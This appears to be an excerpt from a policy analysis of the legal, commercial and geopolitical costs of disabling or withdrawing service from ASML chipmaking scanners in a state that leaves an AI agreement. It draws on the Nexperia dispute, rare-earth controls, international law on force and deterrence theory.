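The company has little property in China for the state to seize. It lists nine manufacturing locations, in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, and none in mainland China. In a seizure, it would lose offices, stocks of parts and whatever it had built at the planned repair centre in Beijing. It also warns that it does not fully insure its risks and that some are uninsurable. Seizure would probably be one of the uninsurable risks.

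Unpaid bills may be worth more than the property. Customers owed ASML about €3.7bn at the end of 2025, judging by the share it reports for its three largest debtors. If Chinese customers owed in proportion to their purchases, they owed about €1.1bn, roughly a year of ASML's service revenue from China. Beijing could tell the fabs not to pay, and those with undelivered orders would also want their deposits back.

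ASML's engineers in China would be harder to replace. Many are Chinese citizens, and they could not simply leave the country when the order to disable the tools came. They might face questioning, exit bans, or pressure to keep the machines running for a new employer. Warning them beforehand would also alert the fabs.

### Claims for breach of contract

Large suppliers of controlled goods normally have contracts that excuse them if a government refuses a licence. Under such a clause, ASML would owe no damages for withholding parts or repairs that the Dutch minister had forbidden. It would probably still have to refund payments for anything it had not delivered.

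Without a clause, ASML would have to rely on the general law. The 1980 UN convention on international sales covers sales between Dutch and Chinese companies unless their contract excludes it. It frees a seller from damages if an obstacle beyond its control prevented delivery and it could not reasonably have been expected to foresee the obstacle when it signed. Dutch law has a similar rule. If an agreement publicly stated that withdrawal would end service, ASML could hardly argue that the ban was unforeseeable, so any contract signed after the agreement would need an express clause.

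An export clause would not protect ASML if it stopped a scanner remotely, because the clause excuses a supplier for failing to do what it promised, whereas a remote stop damages property the customer has already bought. The fab could sue for unlawful interference as well as breach of contract, and claim the profit it lost while its scanners were idle. ASML's contracts very likely cap its liability, but Dutch courts generally do not enforce such a cap when a company causes harm on purpose.

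Such claims could be very large. SMIC's sales were about $8bn in 2024. Lost profit is much smaller than lost sales, but a shutdown at several companies over many months could still produce a claim of several billion euros. ASML held €7.6bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to ASML (2026). An order that covered every ASML tool in China, not just those in fabs making forbidden chips, would lead to much larger claims. China exported $257bn of chips in the first eight months of 2026, according to customs data that Zhang cites, and ASML's machines helped to print a large part of them.

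ASML already warns investors that malware might accidentally reach customers' systems through its products, and that this could bring lawsuits, investigations and criminal liability. A remote stop would be much more serious, because the company would be disrupting those systems deliberately.

### Whose order it was

A binding Dutch order would be ASML's best defence against these claims in a Dutch court. A cabinet request, or a decision by the board that a breakout was too dangerous to tolerate, would protect it much less. ASML could lose billions by acting without a binding order, even though the only practical difference might be a signature.

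An American order would leave ASML caught between the US government and its customers. A Dutch court dealt with nearly the same facts in 1982, after the Reagan administration extended its embargo on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, had agreed to sell 2,400 strings of geophones (ground sensors) to a French buyer for use in the Soviet Union, but refused to deliver them because of the embargo. The president of the district court in The Hague ordered it to deliver, finding that the United States had no jurisdiction under international law to impose the rule on a Dutch company.

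The ruling came in summary proceedings and does not bind today's courts. ASML would also have a better argument than Sensor did, because its tools contain American parts over which Washington can claim jurisdiction. Still, if ASML withdrew service only because the MATCH Act required it, a Chinese fab could sue in the Netherlands and cite the ruling as precedent. The Dutch government has called such American rules unacceptable, which would support the fab's case.

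Sanctions law would protect ASML better than a refused licence. The EU's regulations against Russia contain a "no claims" clause, which bars courts and arbitrators in the EU from compensating listed parties, and Russian parties generally, for contracts that the sanctions disrupted. If an EU regulation with the same clause banned service, it would end most lawsuits in Europe. Without that clause, a fab could win an arbitration in a neutral place such as Singapore and try to collect in any of the more than 170 countries that enforce foreign awards. Dutch judges could refuse to enforce an award that conflicted with public policy, but judges elsewhere might see no reason to.

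### Chinese law

None of these defences would be much use in China, where obeying a foreign order can itself be illegal. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids any organisation to carry out, or help to carry out, discriminatory foreign restrictions on Chinese citizens and companies. The injured party can sue in a Chinese court to stop the conduct and recover damages. If a fab sued ASML in Shanghai, its main evidence would be the same Dutch order that protected the company in Rotterdam.

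Beijing added to these rules in 2026. One new decree, which Sjoerdsma described to the Dutch parliament in June, targets foreign measures with extraterritorial effect that the Chinese government considers contrary to international law and harmful to China's sovereignty, security or development, or to the rights of its citizens and organisations. China can respond with countermeasures, which may also apply outside its borders, and it has announced a list of foreign organisations and individuals that help to carry out the foreign measures. When a member of parliament asked what the list would mean for Dutch companies, the minister declined to speculate.

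IO+ reports that China's decrees this year also threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. A Chinese court applying that rule might not enforce a clause in ASML's contracts that excuses the company when a licence falls through.

The decree applies more clearly to some orders than to others. It clearly covers a U.S. rule that stops a Dutch company from repairing a machine in Shanghai. A Dutch minister who refuses to let parts leave the Netherlands is controlling the country's own exports, so Beijing would have to stretch the meaning of "extraterritorial" to apply the decree. A command sent from Veldhoven to a scanner in Shanghai would take effect entirely in China, so the decree would clearly cover it. But the Chinese government decides which orders count as extraterritorial, and after leaving an agreement it would care little about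 these distinctions.

China's treatment of Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, suggests what penalties a vendor might face. In February 2025 China put the company on its "unreliable entity" list, and a month later it barred the company from exporting sequencers to China. The same penalty would do ASML little harm if a Dutch order had already ended its business there, but a good deal of harm if the order covered only a few fabs and ASML hoped to keep its other Chinese customers.

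Individuals have more to fear than the company. The new list can name them, and Article 286 of China's Criminal Law punishes interference that stops a computer system from working, with more than five years in prison when the consequences are especially serious. Chinese prosecutors could use it against anyone they believed had helped disable a tool remotely, including a local engineer who had only installed the last update. As under Dutch law, withdrawing service would be much safer, so ASML's lawyers in China would have a strong reason to prefer an order that stopped the tools slowly to one that stopped them quickly.

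### When Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy

In July 2025 Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, over EU sanctions, then backed down in little more than a week. Nayara has more than 6,750 petrol stations and a refinery that can process 400,000 barrels a day. The EU had sanctioned it on 18 July, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it, according to WorldECR (2025).

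Nayara petitioned the Delhi High Court to order Microsoft to restore its services. The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) quotes Nayara's complaint that Microsoft had relied on its own "unilateral interpretation" of the EU's sanctions. The complaint had some merit, because neither an American company nor its Indian subsidiary is ordinarily bound by EU law for business done in India. The court issued a notice to Microsoft on 28 July. Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing.

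Nayara said that the court had disposed of the petition in its favour, but Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* reported that the company withdrew it once the services were back. Either way, no judge ruled on whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend the services. The court left Nayara free to return if the problem recurred. Microsoft said it was committed to supporting its customers and was in discussions with the EU, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*.

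Microsoft restored Nayara's service so quickly partly because nobody had explicitly ordered it to cut the company off. If a Dutch minister banned service to a Chinese fab, ASML could not resume it without committing a crime at home, whatever a Chinese court ruled. A cutoff under an explicit order would therefore last longer than one based on a vendor's own reading of the rules. Because ASML could not back down, a Chinese court would also have more time and more reason to punish it than the Delhi court had to punish Microsoft.

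The case also shows that a software cut-off may matter little compared with other pressures. Nayara had to run its refinery at a lower rate, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. A scanner depends on its vendor much more than a refinery depends on its email, so the case is better evidence of how vendors behave than of what happens to the customer.

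### ASML's case for staying

ASML says decisions of this kind are not its to make. In late 2025 the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked the company about five shipments in 2024 to Chinese customers that NOS had linked to the defence industry. In the correspondence that NOS (2025) published, ASML replied that the items were older, generic parts that needed no licence. It added that a supplier cannot judge whether a particular Chinese chipmaker should fall under export controls, because national security is the responsibility of governments. This position is reasonable for a company and useful to a government making a threat, because it means that ASML would probably obey a clear order and would do nothing without one.

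ASML is less neutral about whether governments should end service. Fouquet's argument that others would take over the work implies that ASML and its home government would lose influence over the tools and no longer know what happened to them. IO+ reports that the bill's critics also worry that Chinese chipmakers might take apart, modify and copy the scanners. Dassen told reporters in October that the MATCH Act would speed up the development of competing Chinese tools. That is consistent with Fouquet's remark that Chinese toolmakers lack motivation, since a ban would motivate them.

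ASML's arguments have some truth in them, but they conflict. If Chinese fabs could easily replace its engineers, ASML's presence gives it little influence to lose. If they couldn't, a ban would seriously damage their output, as supporters of the ban say. The argument about information holds in either case, because engineers who visit a fab every week can see which tools are busy and how well they are running, even if the fab could keep operating without them.

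That influence has not restrained Chinese chipmakers so far, either. ASML went on servicing immersion tools while SMIC learned to print 7 nm chips on them, and Huawei now gets its Ascend AI chips from such production. ASML could fairly reply that nobody had asked it to prevent this and that the work was legal under its licences. But then the influence exists only if a government is willing to use it, and ASML has said that it will not judge its customers on its own.

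The argument supports continuing service while an AI agreement holds, so that the vendor still has something to withhold. It is weak after a breakout, when ASML's engineers would be maintaining the machines that made the forbidden chips. But ASML would have equally strong reasons to stay then (its revenue, its staff and its view into the fabs), and it would use them to lobby the Dutch cabinet.

A selective order would meet part of the objection. The Dutch government could end service at the fabs making forbidden chips and let ASML keep servicing those making chips for cars and appliances. ASML would keep most of its income and still see some of what the industry was doing, and Beijing would still have something to lose. But parts and engineers could move from one fab to another. ASML could limit this by replacing each part only when it got the old one back, and by counting its parts regularly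 for as long as Beijing let it in.

### Nikon and Canon

If Japan stayed out of the threat, Nikon and Canon could gain the Chinese customers that ASML lost. A weak yen would help them by keeping their prices low, and ASML complains that the currency has already made Japanese prices harder to match.

Nikon's production capacity would limit its gains. It sells only a handful of immersion tools in a typical year, so replacing China's stock would take decades at that pace. Repairing ASML's scanners would be quicker but difficult. The lenses come from Germany's Zeiss, ASML's sole supplier of optics under an exclusive arrangement, and the software is ASML's own. Nikon's engineers could probably help with alignment and general upkeep, but they would have neither the manuals nor the spare parts, and ASML might sue them for using its trade secrets.

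If Japan joined, Canon and Nikon would lose their Chinese sales and service, and Chinese law would treat them much as it treated ASML. They have more to lose outside the chip business than ASML, whose only Chinese customers are in the chip industry. Canon sells printers, cameras and medical scanners in China and Nikon sells cameras, so a penalty could affect products unrelated to lithography.

Canon would have the weakest reason to take part, because fabs use its older types of scanner to make many ordinary chips that no agreement would forbid. If it were ordered to stop servicing these scanners, Canon would lose customers across the Chinese chip industry, and a breakout would slow only slightly. Nikon's immersion tools matter more to a breakout, so a government that wanted both companies' cooperation could ask for Nikon's first and leave most of Canon's business alone.

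## What a shutdown would cost the governments behind it

The toolmakers would lose sales and face lawsuits, and a withdrawing state could also punish their home countries. It could cut off goods those countries need, seize their companies' property, attack their computer systems or, at the extreme, use force. Recent cases involve only the milder measures. Since 2025 China has used its hold over supply chains against the Netherlands and the United States, and both made concessions within two months.

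### The Nexperia affair

Nexperia makes simple chips that cars need in systems such as power steering, airbags and central locking. Its factories in Germany and Britain produce the wafers, and plants in Asia cut, package and test the chips. Between 70% and 80% of its output goes to China for this finishing work, according to the BBC's *Battle over Chinese chip maker rocks global car industry*. DutchNews.nl (2025) puts the Chinese site's output at about 50 billion chips a year.

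On 4 October 2025, four days after the Dutch minister Karremans issued his order to Nexperia, China began requiring licences for exports from the company's Chinese sites. Karremans told parliament that uncertainty about the licences and long waiting times had left customers short of chips and forced some to stop production. Nexperia supplies 49% of the electronic components in Europe's car industry, according to a Handelsblatt figure in Crellin's *China to exempt Nexperia chips from semiconductor export ban* (2025). These are presumably simple parts such as transistors and diodes, but car factories can't run without them.

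Some of the best-documented losses were at Honda, a Japanese company with no part in the dispute. It stopped its plant in Celaya, Mexico, on 28 October (Transport Topics, *Honda's Profit Slips as Trump's Tariffs Take Toll*) and told dealers that the shortage would affect about 110,000 vehicles built in North America (CDG News, *Honda trims profit outlook as tariffs and Nexperia fallout disrupt production*, 2025). Honda estimated the cost at ¥150bn (Nation Thailand, *Honda lowers full-year profit forecast*, 2025), or about $1bn, which is about half of Nexperia's annual sales.

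Washington and Beijing were mainly responsible for ending the block. Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, and on 1 November the two governments announced that exports would resume. Companies could apply to China for exemptions. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it, and called China's measures a show of goodwill. He kept only the requirement that Nexperia tell him if it moved production equipment or knowledge between its sites.

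The Dutch minister gave in to Chinese pressure, but Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, did not get control back. An Amsterdam court had separately suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and put nearly all the shares under a trustee. In February 2026 the court upheld the suspension and ordered an investigation, according to Reuters' *Dutch court orders investigation into Nexperia* (2026).

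The suspension did not end the shortage. On 27 November, Nexperia's Dutch managers were still asking their Chinese colleagues in an open letter to talk to them, according to Automotive Logistics' *Semiconductor supply chain disruption*. The company did not report until July 2026 that it was giving customers more capacity every week, after months of short supply (*Nexperia fährt Chip-Produktion wieder hoch* (2026)). In October, Nieuws.nl's *Nexperia ziet omzet verder groeien na breuk met Chinese tak* (2026) reported another quarter of growing revenue.

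By then the company had split in practice. Its court-appointed managers say that Wingtech controls the Chinese subsidiaries, and Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace them, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026) reports that the Chinese arm has found other sources of wafers. The affair also hurt Wingtech, whose revenue fell 93% in the first nine months of 2026.

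Karremans seems to have underestimated how far the dispute would spread. He told parliament in December 2025 that he had weighed the economic and legal risks and considered several scenarios beforehand, but had not originally meant to involve many other countries or seek publicity. Tom Nunlist of the consultancy Trivium China told the BBC that, as he understood it, leaders in Brussels had not known about the order in advance and were unhappy with it. The political damage at home was limited. According to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch MPs show more understanding for Nexperia intervention* (2025), most members of parliament accepted the minister's explanation but thought he might have handled the matter differently.

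The Dutch order concerned one company and let its normal production continue. An order to disable scanners would hit an industry that Beijing considers vital, so Beijing would probably respond more harshly. But the Netherlands would have more support. In 2025 it acted alone under an obscure statute, and European carmakers wanted the dispute over quickly. After a breakout it would be acting with other governments, against a state that had left an agreement they all considered important.

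### Rare earths

China's strongest lever is its control of rare earths, 17 metals that go into powerful magnets, lasers and many other products. It refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of the metals, including dysprosium and terbium, which are needed for high-performance magnets. In May, Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week because it was short of magnets.

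On 9 October 2025 China extended its export controls to five more rare-earth elements, processing technology and some battery materials. For the first time it also claimed control over products made abroad, even if Chinese rare earths accounted for only 0.1% of their value. Officials would individually review applications for materials used to make advanced chips or the equipment that produces them. ASML's scanners rely on rare-earth magnets to move wafers quickly and precisely, so the rules gave China a ready way to retaliate against a lithography shutdown.

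The October rules barely took effect. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, and after the meeting in South Korea China suspended the rules for a year but kept the April licence requirements. In return, Washington made several concessions, including suspending a new rule that extended its blacklist to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted firms. That rule had threatened Nexperia through its Chinese parent.

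Beijing must now keep renewing its suspension of rare earth controls. On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension ran out, the commerce ministry extended it by only two months, to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). A separate suspension, of curbs on exports of critical minerals to the United States, now runs to 27 January (Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026)). If China left an AI agreement that month, it could restore the controls by letting the suspensions expire. A lapse on a scanner would work the same way, but China's mechanism already exists.

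Using the controls also hurts China, because customers look for other suppliers. In 2010, during a dispute over islands in the East China Sea, shipments of Chinese rare earths to Japan stopped for about two months. Japan then invested in an Australian mine and reduced China's share of its supply from about 90% to about 60%. That took more than a decade, so stockpiles would help governments far more than new suppliers in the months after a shutdown.

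### Warnings to The Hague and Tokyo

Beijing has also tried to stop such measures in advance. On 4 September 2024 Het Financieele Dagblad reported that China was threatening to shut ASML out of its market. Two days later the Dutch government published its extension of the export controls to older lithography tools anyway. Two members of parliament asked what the threat was and how much damage it could do. Klever refused to discuss confidential diplomatic talks or to speculate about the effects (Hirsch, Thijssen and Klever 2024, *Vragen van de leden Hirsch en Thijssen*).

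If China made the threat, it did not carry it out, and its fabs kept buying from ASML. The threat was weak because the fabs needed the machines. It would be even weaker against a government that had just stopped ASML from serving those fabs, so Beijing would have to punish the Netherlands in some other way.

The warning to Japan was broader and directly covered servicing. According to press reports in September 2024, senior Chinese officials had repeatedly told Japanese counterparts to expect severe economic retaliation if Tokyo further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Toyota had told the Japanese government that it feared losing access to minerals it needed to make cars. The warning may help explain why Tokyo still lets Japanese companies service restricted Chinese fabs, though it also has commercial reasons to allow it.

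Japan has more reason than the Netherlands to take such warnings seriously. In November 2025 prime minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could lead Japan to use its armed forces. Beijing responded by advising its citizens not to visit Japan and halting imports of Japanese seafood. Since a remark provoked that response, disabling Chinese fabs would provoke a much stronger one.

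### Seized property, leaks and cyber operations

Beijing can take foreign companies' property through the courts, at the request of a Chinese company and without a government order. In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia in Dongguan for CNY 8bn (about $1.2bn). By August the court had frozen CNY 2.1bn of assets belonging to Nexperia and a sister company, along with their stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Wingtech also asked the Chinese court to give it all the shares in the Dutch parent company, free of charge, unless the Amsterdam investigation ended.

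On 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to drop that claim, and backed most of its orders with fines of up to €300m in total. Wingtech says the ruling has no legal effect in China. Nexperia is suing Wingtech in the Netherlands for $2bn (Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026)). The two governments had agreed in July to help the companies settle the dispute through talks (Xinhua's *China, Netherlands agree to help firms resolve Nexperia dispute* (2026)), with little result so far.

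ASML has little property in China to seize, but the Dutch companies Philips, NXP and Heineken have large interests there. They would lobby the cabinet against a shutdown, or for a quick end to one.

Some retaliation is harder to trace. In late November 2025 a Chinese-language website in Hungary published the names of six Dutch intelligence officers. De Volkskrant linked this to the Nexperia dispute, and Techzine's *Nexperia live blog* calls it an apparent act of Chinese retaliation. Beijing could deny involvement, but the officers could probably never work under cover abroad again.

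Cyber operations would be more serious. In February 2024 Dutch military intelligence announced that Chinese state hackers had broken into a defence ministry network used for research. The hackers were spying, but the same access can be used for sabotage. The nearest precedent for sabotage as revenge comes from Iran. In 2012, after the Stuxnet virus, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, had wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, another virus wiped some 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco. American officials blamed Iran. Saudi Arabia had not launched Stuxnet, so a state that only supported a remote shutdown could be a target too.

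China could also respond in kind. In November 2024, during a commercial dispute, someone in China remotely disabled solar inverters in the United States and elsewhere that were made by the Chinese company Deye. Inverters convert the current from solar panels for household use. The Netherlands has more solar panels per person than almost any other country, and many of them run on Chinese inverters. If the Dutch government ordered ASML to stop machines in China over the network, it could hardly argue that nobody should disable equipment remotely. Withdrawing service instead would not set that precedent.

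### Whether a remote stop counts as force

The legal classification of a remote shutdown affects what the target may lawfully do in return. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which international lawyers wrote at the invitation of a NATO-linked research centre, offers the usual test for cyber operations. Under it, an operation counts as force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as force.

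A command that ruined a scanner's optics would resemble Stuxnet, which the lawyers in the Tallinn group regarded as a use of force. A software lock would stop the machine without physically damaging it, and lawyers disagree about whether loss of function alone can amount to a use of force. In July 2019 the Dutch government told parliament that it could not rule out that a cyber operation with "a very serious financial or economic impact" might qualify as the use of force. Remotely stopping every advanced fab in China would have that kind of impact, and Beijing's lawyers would quote the statement against the Dutch.

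If a remote stop counted as force, China might claim a right to defend itself by military means. The International Court of Justice held in the 1986 Nicaragua case that only the gravest uses of force amount to an "armed attack", which triggers that right. On this view, China could not lawfully respond to a remote stop with military force. But the United States has long held that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence. If Washington helped carry out a remote stop, China could cite the American position to justify a military response.

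Even below that threshold, a remote stop would probably be unlawful without a legal justification. The Dutch government accepts that a cyber operation can violate another state's sovereignty. International law also forbids states from coercing one another on matters each may decide for itself. Once China had left an agreement, whether to make AI chips would arguably be its own decision, and stopping its scanners until it returned would clearly be coercion. The governments would have to defend the stop as a countermeasure, which requires an earlier breach by China.

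Withdrawing service has a much stronger legal basis than disabling the tools remotely. When states negotiated the UN Charter in 1945, they rejected a Brazilian proposal to extend the ban on force to economic measures. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice found that the American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not breach the customary rule against intervention. Refusing to license spare parts is a narrower measure than that embargo.

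Whether a shutdown counts as a use of force by the Netherlands also depends on who ordered it. International law generally holds a state responsible for a company's act if the state ordered it. If ASML stopped the machines on its own initiative, the Netherlands would not have used force. A binding government order would protect ASML's managers in a Dutch court, but it would also make the government answerable to China.

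China is very unlikely to attack the Netherlands, a NATO member, whether or not a remote shutdown legally counts as an act of war. Taiwan and Japan are more exposed, and Beijing could use a shutdown to justify pressure on them at sea or in the air. The legal question would probably matter more to other governments, because a state that considered a shutdown an act of war would hesitate to join the coalition. If the Netherlands, Japan or the United States stayed out, that would leave gaps that Chinese fabs could use.

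### Who would run short of ordinary chips

The immersion DUV scanners that print AI chips also make memory chips and many of the controllers in cars, phones and household appliances. Older DUV tools, which a broad order might also cover, make simpler parts. China has about a third of the world's capacity for making these less advanced chips. Its total chip exports were running at about $32bn a month in 2026, though part of that came from foreign companies' plants in China, which an order might spare.

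A full stop of China's scanners could cause a chip shortage comparable to the one during the pandemic, and the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and the United States would all be among the countries hurt. Carmakers cut their chip orders when sales fell in the pandemic, and were last in the queue when demand recovered (van der Lugt, 2024, *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*). The consultancy AlixPartners estimated in September 2021 that the shortage would cost them $210bn in sales and 7.7 million vehicles that year. Makers of breathing machines and other medical devices also struggled to get chips.

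A chip spends two or three months in the fab, so after a remote stop, factories elsewhere would run short later than they did after the Nexperia block, which halted Honda's plant within 24 days. They could use the time to find other suppliers for some parts. Companies such as Infineon, NXP and Texas Instruments make chips similar to Nexperia's, but parts are often designed for a particular car and take time to replace.

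The Chinese government would largely decide who went short of chips. If half the scanners stopped, it could use the rest to make AI chips first, then chips for Chinese carmakers, and chips for export last. The governments behind the shutdown would suffer the shortage while China kept making the forbidden chips. An order covering only the fabs that make forbidden chips would do less damage at first, but Beijing could still retaliate by cutting exports of ordinary chips, as it did with Nexperia's.

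Withdrawing service would cause a milder shortage than disabling the tools, because the supply of AI chips would fall well before that of ordinary chips, and the slow decline would give other countries time to build capacity. The governments behind it would be harmed less because the threat would take longer to work.

### China, South Korea and the United States compared

| Withdrawing state | What others would run short of | Most likely retaliation | Risk of force |
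|---|---|---|---|
| China | Ordinary chips for cars and appliances; some memory | Rare-earth controls, export blocks, seizures, cyber operations | Low against the Netherlands; higher around Taiwan |
| South Korea | Memory for almost every computer and phone | Limits on memory exports; seizure of ASML's site there | Very low |
| United States | Processors from Intel; AI chips too, if the order covered TSMC's fabs in Taiwan | A halt to laser exports, tariffs, financial sanctions, less military protection | Very low; the loss of protection matters more |

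South Korea would be the least able to retaliate, but a shutdown there might cause the worst shortage. Samsung and SK hynix make about two-thirds of the world's DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, and demand from AI had already made it scarce in 2026. Because the two companies use EUV tools, the faster kind of disablement might work against them. The shortage would then affect every computer maker within months, including those in the countries that ordered the shutdown.

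The 2019 dispute with Japan suggests how South Korea would react. After Tokyo tightened controls on chipmaking materials, South Korean consumers boycotted Japanese goods, and beer imports from Japan fell by 99.9% in September. The government also announced that it would leave an intelligence-sharing agreement with Japan, then suspended the decision in November under American pressure. A similar reaction to a shutdown would be unpleasant for Tokyo and The Hague, but far easier to bear than a Chinese embargo on rare earths. South Korea also depends on American troops, so if Washington supported the shutdown and Seoul left the agreement in response, Seoul would probably return quickly.

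The Netherlands would suffer most from a shutdown aimed at the United States. Washington could stop exports of the lasers that ASML needs, shut Dutch banks out of the dollar system or reduce its commitment to European defence. Europe also buys more than half of its liquefied natural gas from the United States. Van der Lugt writes that the Americans made their support for Ukraine part of the negotiations in 2023, when they wanted the Dutch to restrict exports of immersion tools to a third country. An attempt to stop American fabs would bring much heavier pressure.

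The Dutch government is already worried by a far smaller dispute with Washington. In June 2026 Sjoerdsma lobbied there against the MATCH Act and told Bloomberg that "the stakes for the Netherlands may be very high", according to The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs*. A cabinet that lobbies this hard to keep selling scanners to China would need an extraordinary reason to confront the United States over fabs in Oregon.

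### Set against the cost of a breakout

All these costs may be small compared with what the agreement is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues, who drafted a treaty on superintelligence, fear that superintelligence could kill everyone. A shutdown would be worth its cost even on much milder assumptions. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. Suppose a catastrophe would cost ten years of output, and a breakout raised its probability by one percentage point. The expected loss would be $12 trillion, so disabling the scanners would be worth $6 trillion if it removed half of that risk. That is 12 times the cost of a shutdown even if the shutdown cost $500 billion, which is more than double the estimate for the carmakers' chip shortage in 2021.

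The result depends on how well disablement works. If withdrawing service slowed the breakout only enough to remove a twentieth of the risk, it would be worth $600bn, which is close to the assumed cost. A state that already had a large stock of AI chips might be slowed even less. Someone who believes a breakout would be catastrophic therefore has a strong reason to want a faster method than the one governments can lawfully use today.

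The costs and benefits would also be divided unevenly between countries. The Dutch economy is about 1% of the world's, so by this measure the Netherlands would receive about $60bn of the $6 trillion benefit. If it bore a tenth of the $500bn cost, it would pay $50bn. A shutdown that greatly benefited the world would therefore be barely worthwhile for the country that had to order it, and with the slower method that country would clearly lose. Allies could change this by sharing the cost, for example by promising the Netherlands minerals, chips and compensation.

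The other comparison is with bombing the fabs, which the draft treaty's "protective actions" might allow. A software lock kills nobody and the vendor can remove it, whereas a missile strike on a fab would kill workers, could release toxic gases such as arsine, and would destroy equipment that takes years to replace. China also has nuclear weapons, and SMIC's advanced fabs are in and around Shanghai, one of the largest cities in the world.

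A remote shutdown of lithography tools, even if lawyers classed it as a use of force, would be mild compared with Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. That attack was about as limited as such a strike can be, but it killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. The Security Council, including the United States, condemned it unanimously, and Iraq went on to expand its nuclear weapons programme in secret.

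A government would rarely face a simple choice between shutting down a fab's tools and striking the fab. A strike destroys a fab within minutes, whereas withdrawing service works slowly and a fab can evade a remote stop. A government that believed a breakout was intolerable might withdraw service first, suffer the retaliation, and then have to decide whether to strike anyway, with the fabs still running.

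## What a withdrawing state would expect

The threat has to deter the people who would plan a breakout. Suppose they are officials in Beijing whose leaders have asked whether China should leave an AI agreement and use its fabs to make forbidden chips. The officials can't know what the Dutch cabinet would do, and the cabinet may not know either. They would need to estimate how likely the scanners are to stop and how much damage that would do. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, similarly describes deterrence over Taiwan as a matter of how severe a threat is and how likely someone is to carry it out.

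### Why the planners might not believe it

The economist Thomas Schelling explained that threats are hard to believe because punishing someone usually hurts the punisher too. If the target goes ahead anyway, the threat has already failed, and carrying it out only hurts the punisher further. A target that understands this may ignore the threat. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued that a bargainer can gain strength by giving up the freedom to back down, for example by staking a reputation on the outcome or by sending an agent whose instructions cannot change.

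A threat to disable scanners is more credible than a threat of pure punishment, because disabling them would still reduce the output of forbidden chips after the state had withdrawn. This reason weakens if the tools fail slowly, because the governments behind the shutdown would then be accepting large losses for little more than revenge.

The governments can still back down. Dutch officials still decide each export licence case by case, and the withdrawing state's planners would notice that.

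In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) also described "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government that would never choose a disaster may be willing to run some risk of one, so it can credibly threaten to start something it does not fully control. The threat to the scanners is partly of this kind. Outsiders don't know whether ASML can remotely stop the tools in China, and nobody can predict how a cabinet would behave in a crisis. The planners could be deterred by the threat of a shutdown even if they thought one unlikely, but they can reduce the risk by unplugging the scanners.

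A government can also make a threat more believable by doing something expensive now, such as mobilizing troops, or by ensuring that it will suffer if it backs down later, usually because voters would punish its leaders. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, called the first sinking costs and the second tying hands. In his mathematical model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. Fearon admitted that the model's reasoning doesn't seem to hold in every real crisis.

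The Netherlands has kept EUV tools out of China since 2019, and ASML has gone without the income from those sales. This is good evidence that the Dutch take chip controls seriously, but the income already lost gives them no reason to do more after a breakout. No Dutch leader has promised to disable anything, so the government could decline to act without breaking a commitment. Dutch voters would probably be angrier about a shortage of car parts than about scanners still running in Shanghai.

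The dispute over the MATCH Act may even make the Dutch government less willing to disable tools at Washington's request. *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prime minister Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and promised to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami. After saying that, Jetten would suffer politically if he cut off Chinese fabs because Washington asked. A request from a treaty body would be easier to accept.

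#### Threatened and imposed sanctions

Older lists of economic sanctions mostly covered sanctions that governments had imposed, so they missed threats that worked without being carried out. The newer Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) data set also includes threats. It covers about 1,400 cases between 1945 and 2005 and distinguishes cases in which the target gave way from those in which the sender did. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in 2003 that targets give way more often when a government threatens sanctions than after it imposes them.

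This is encouraging for someone negotiating an agreement, but much less so for a minister facing a breakout. Targets that give way early tend to have the most to lose or the least interest in the dispute. A state that withdraws despite a published threat has already decided that it can bear the consequences or that nobody will act. Many of the cases are also ordinary trade disputes with much less at stake.

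### The design-software cut-off of 2025

In May 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of electronic design automation (EDA) software to China, a case the planners would know very well. Engineers can't design a modern chip without this software, and the three suppliers restricted, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, have more than 70% of the Chinese market. *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (Siemens, 2025) says that the department notified Siemens' American software business on 23 May. A statement from Synopsys (2025) says that the company received its letter on 29 May and suspended its financial forecasts.

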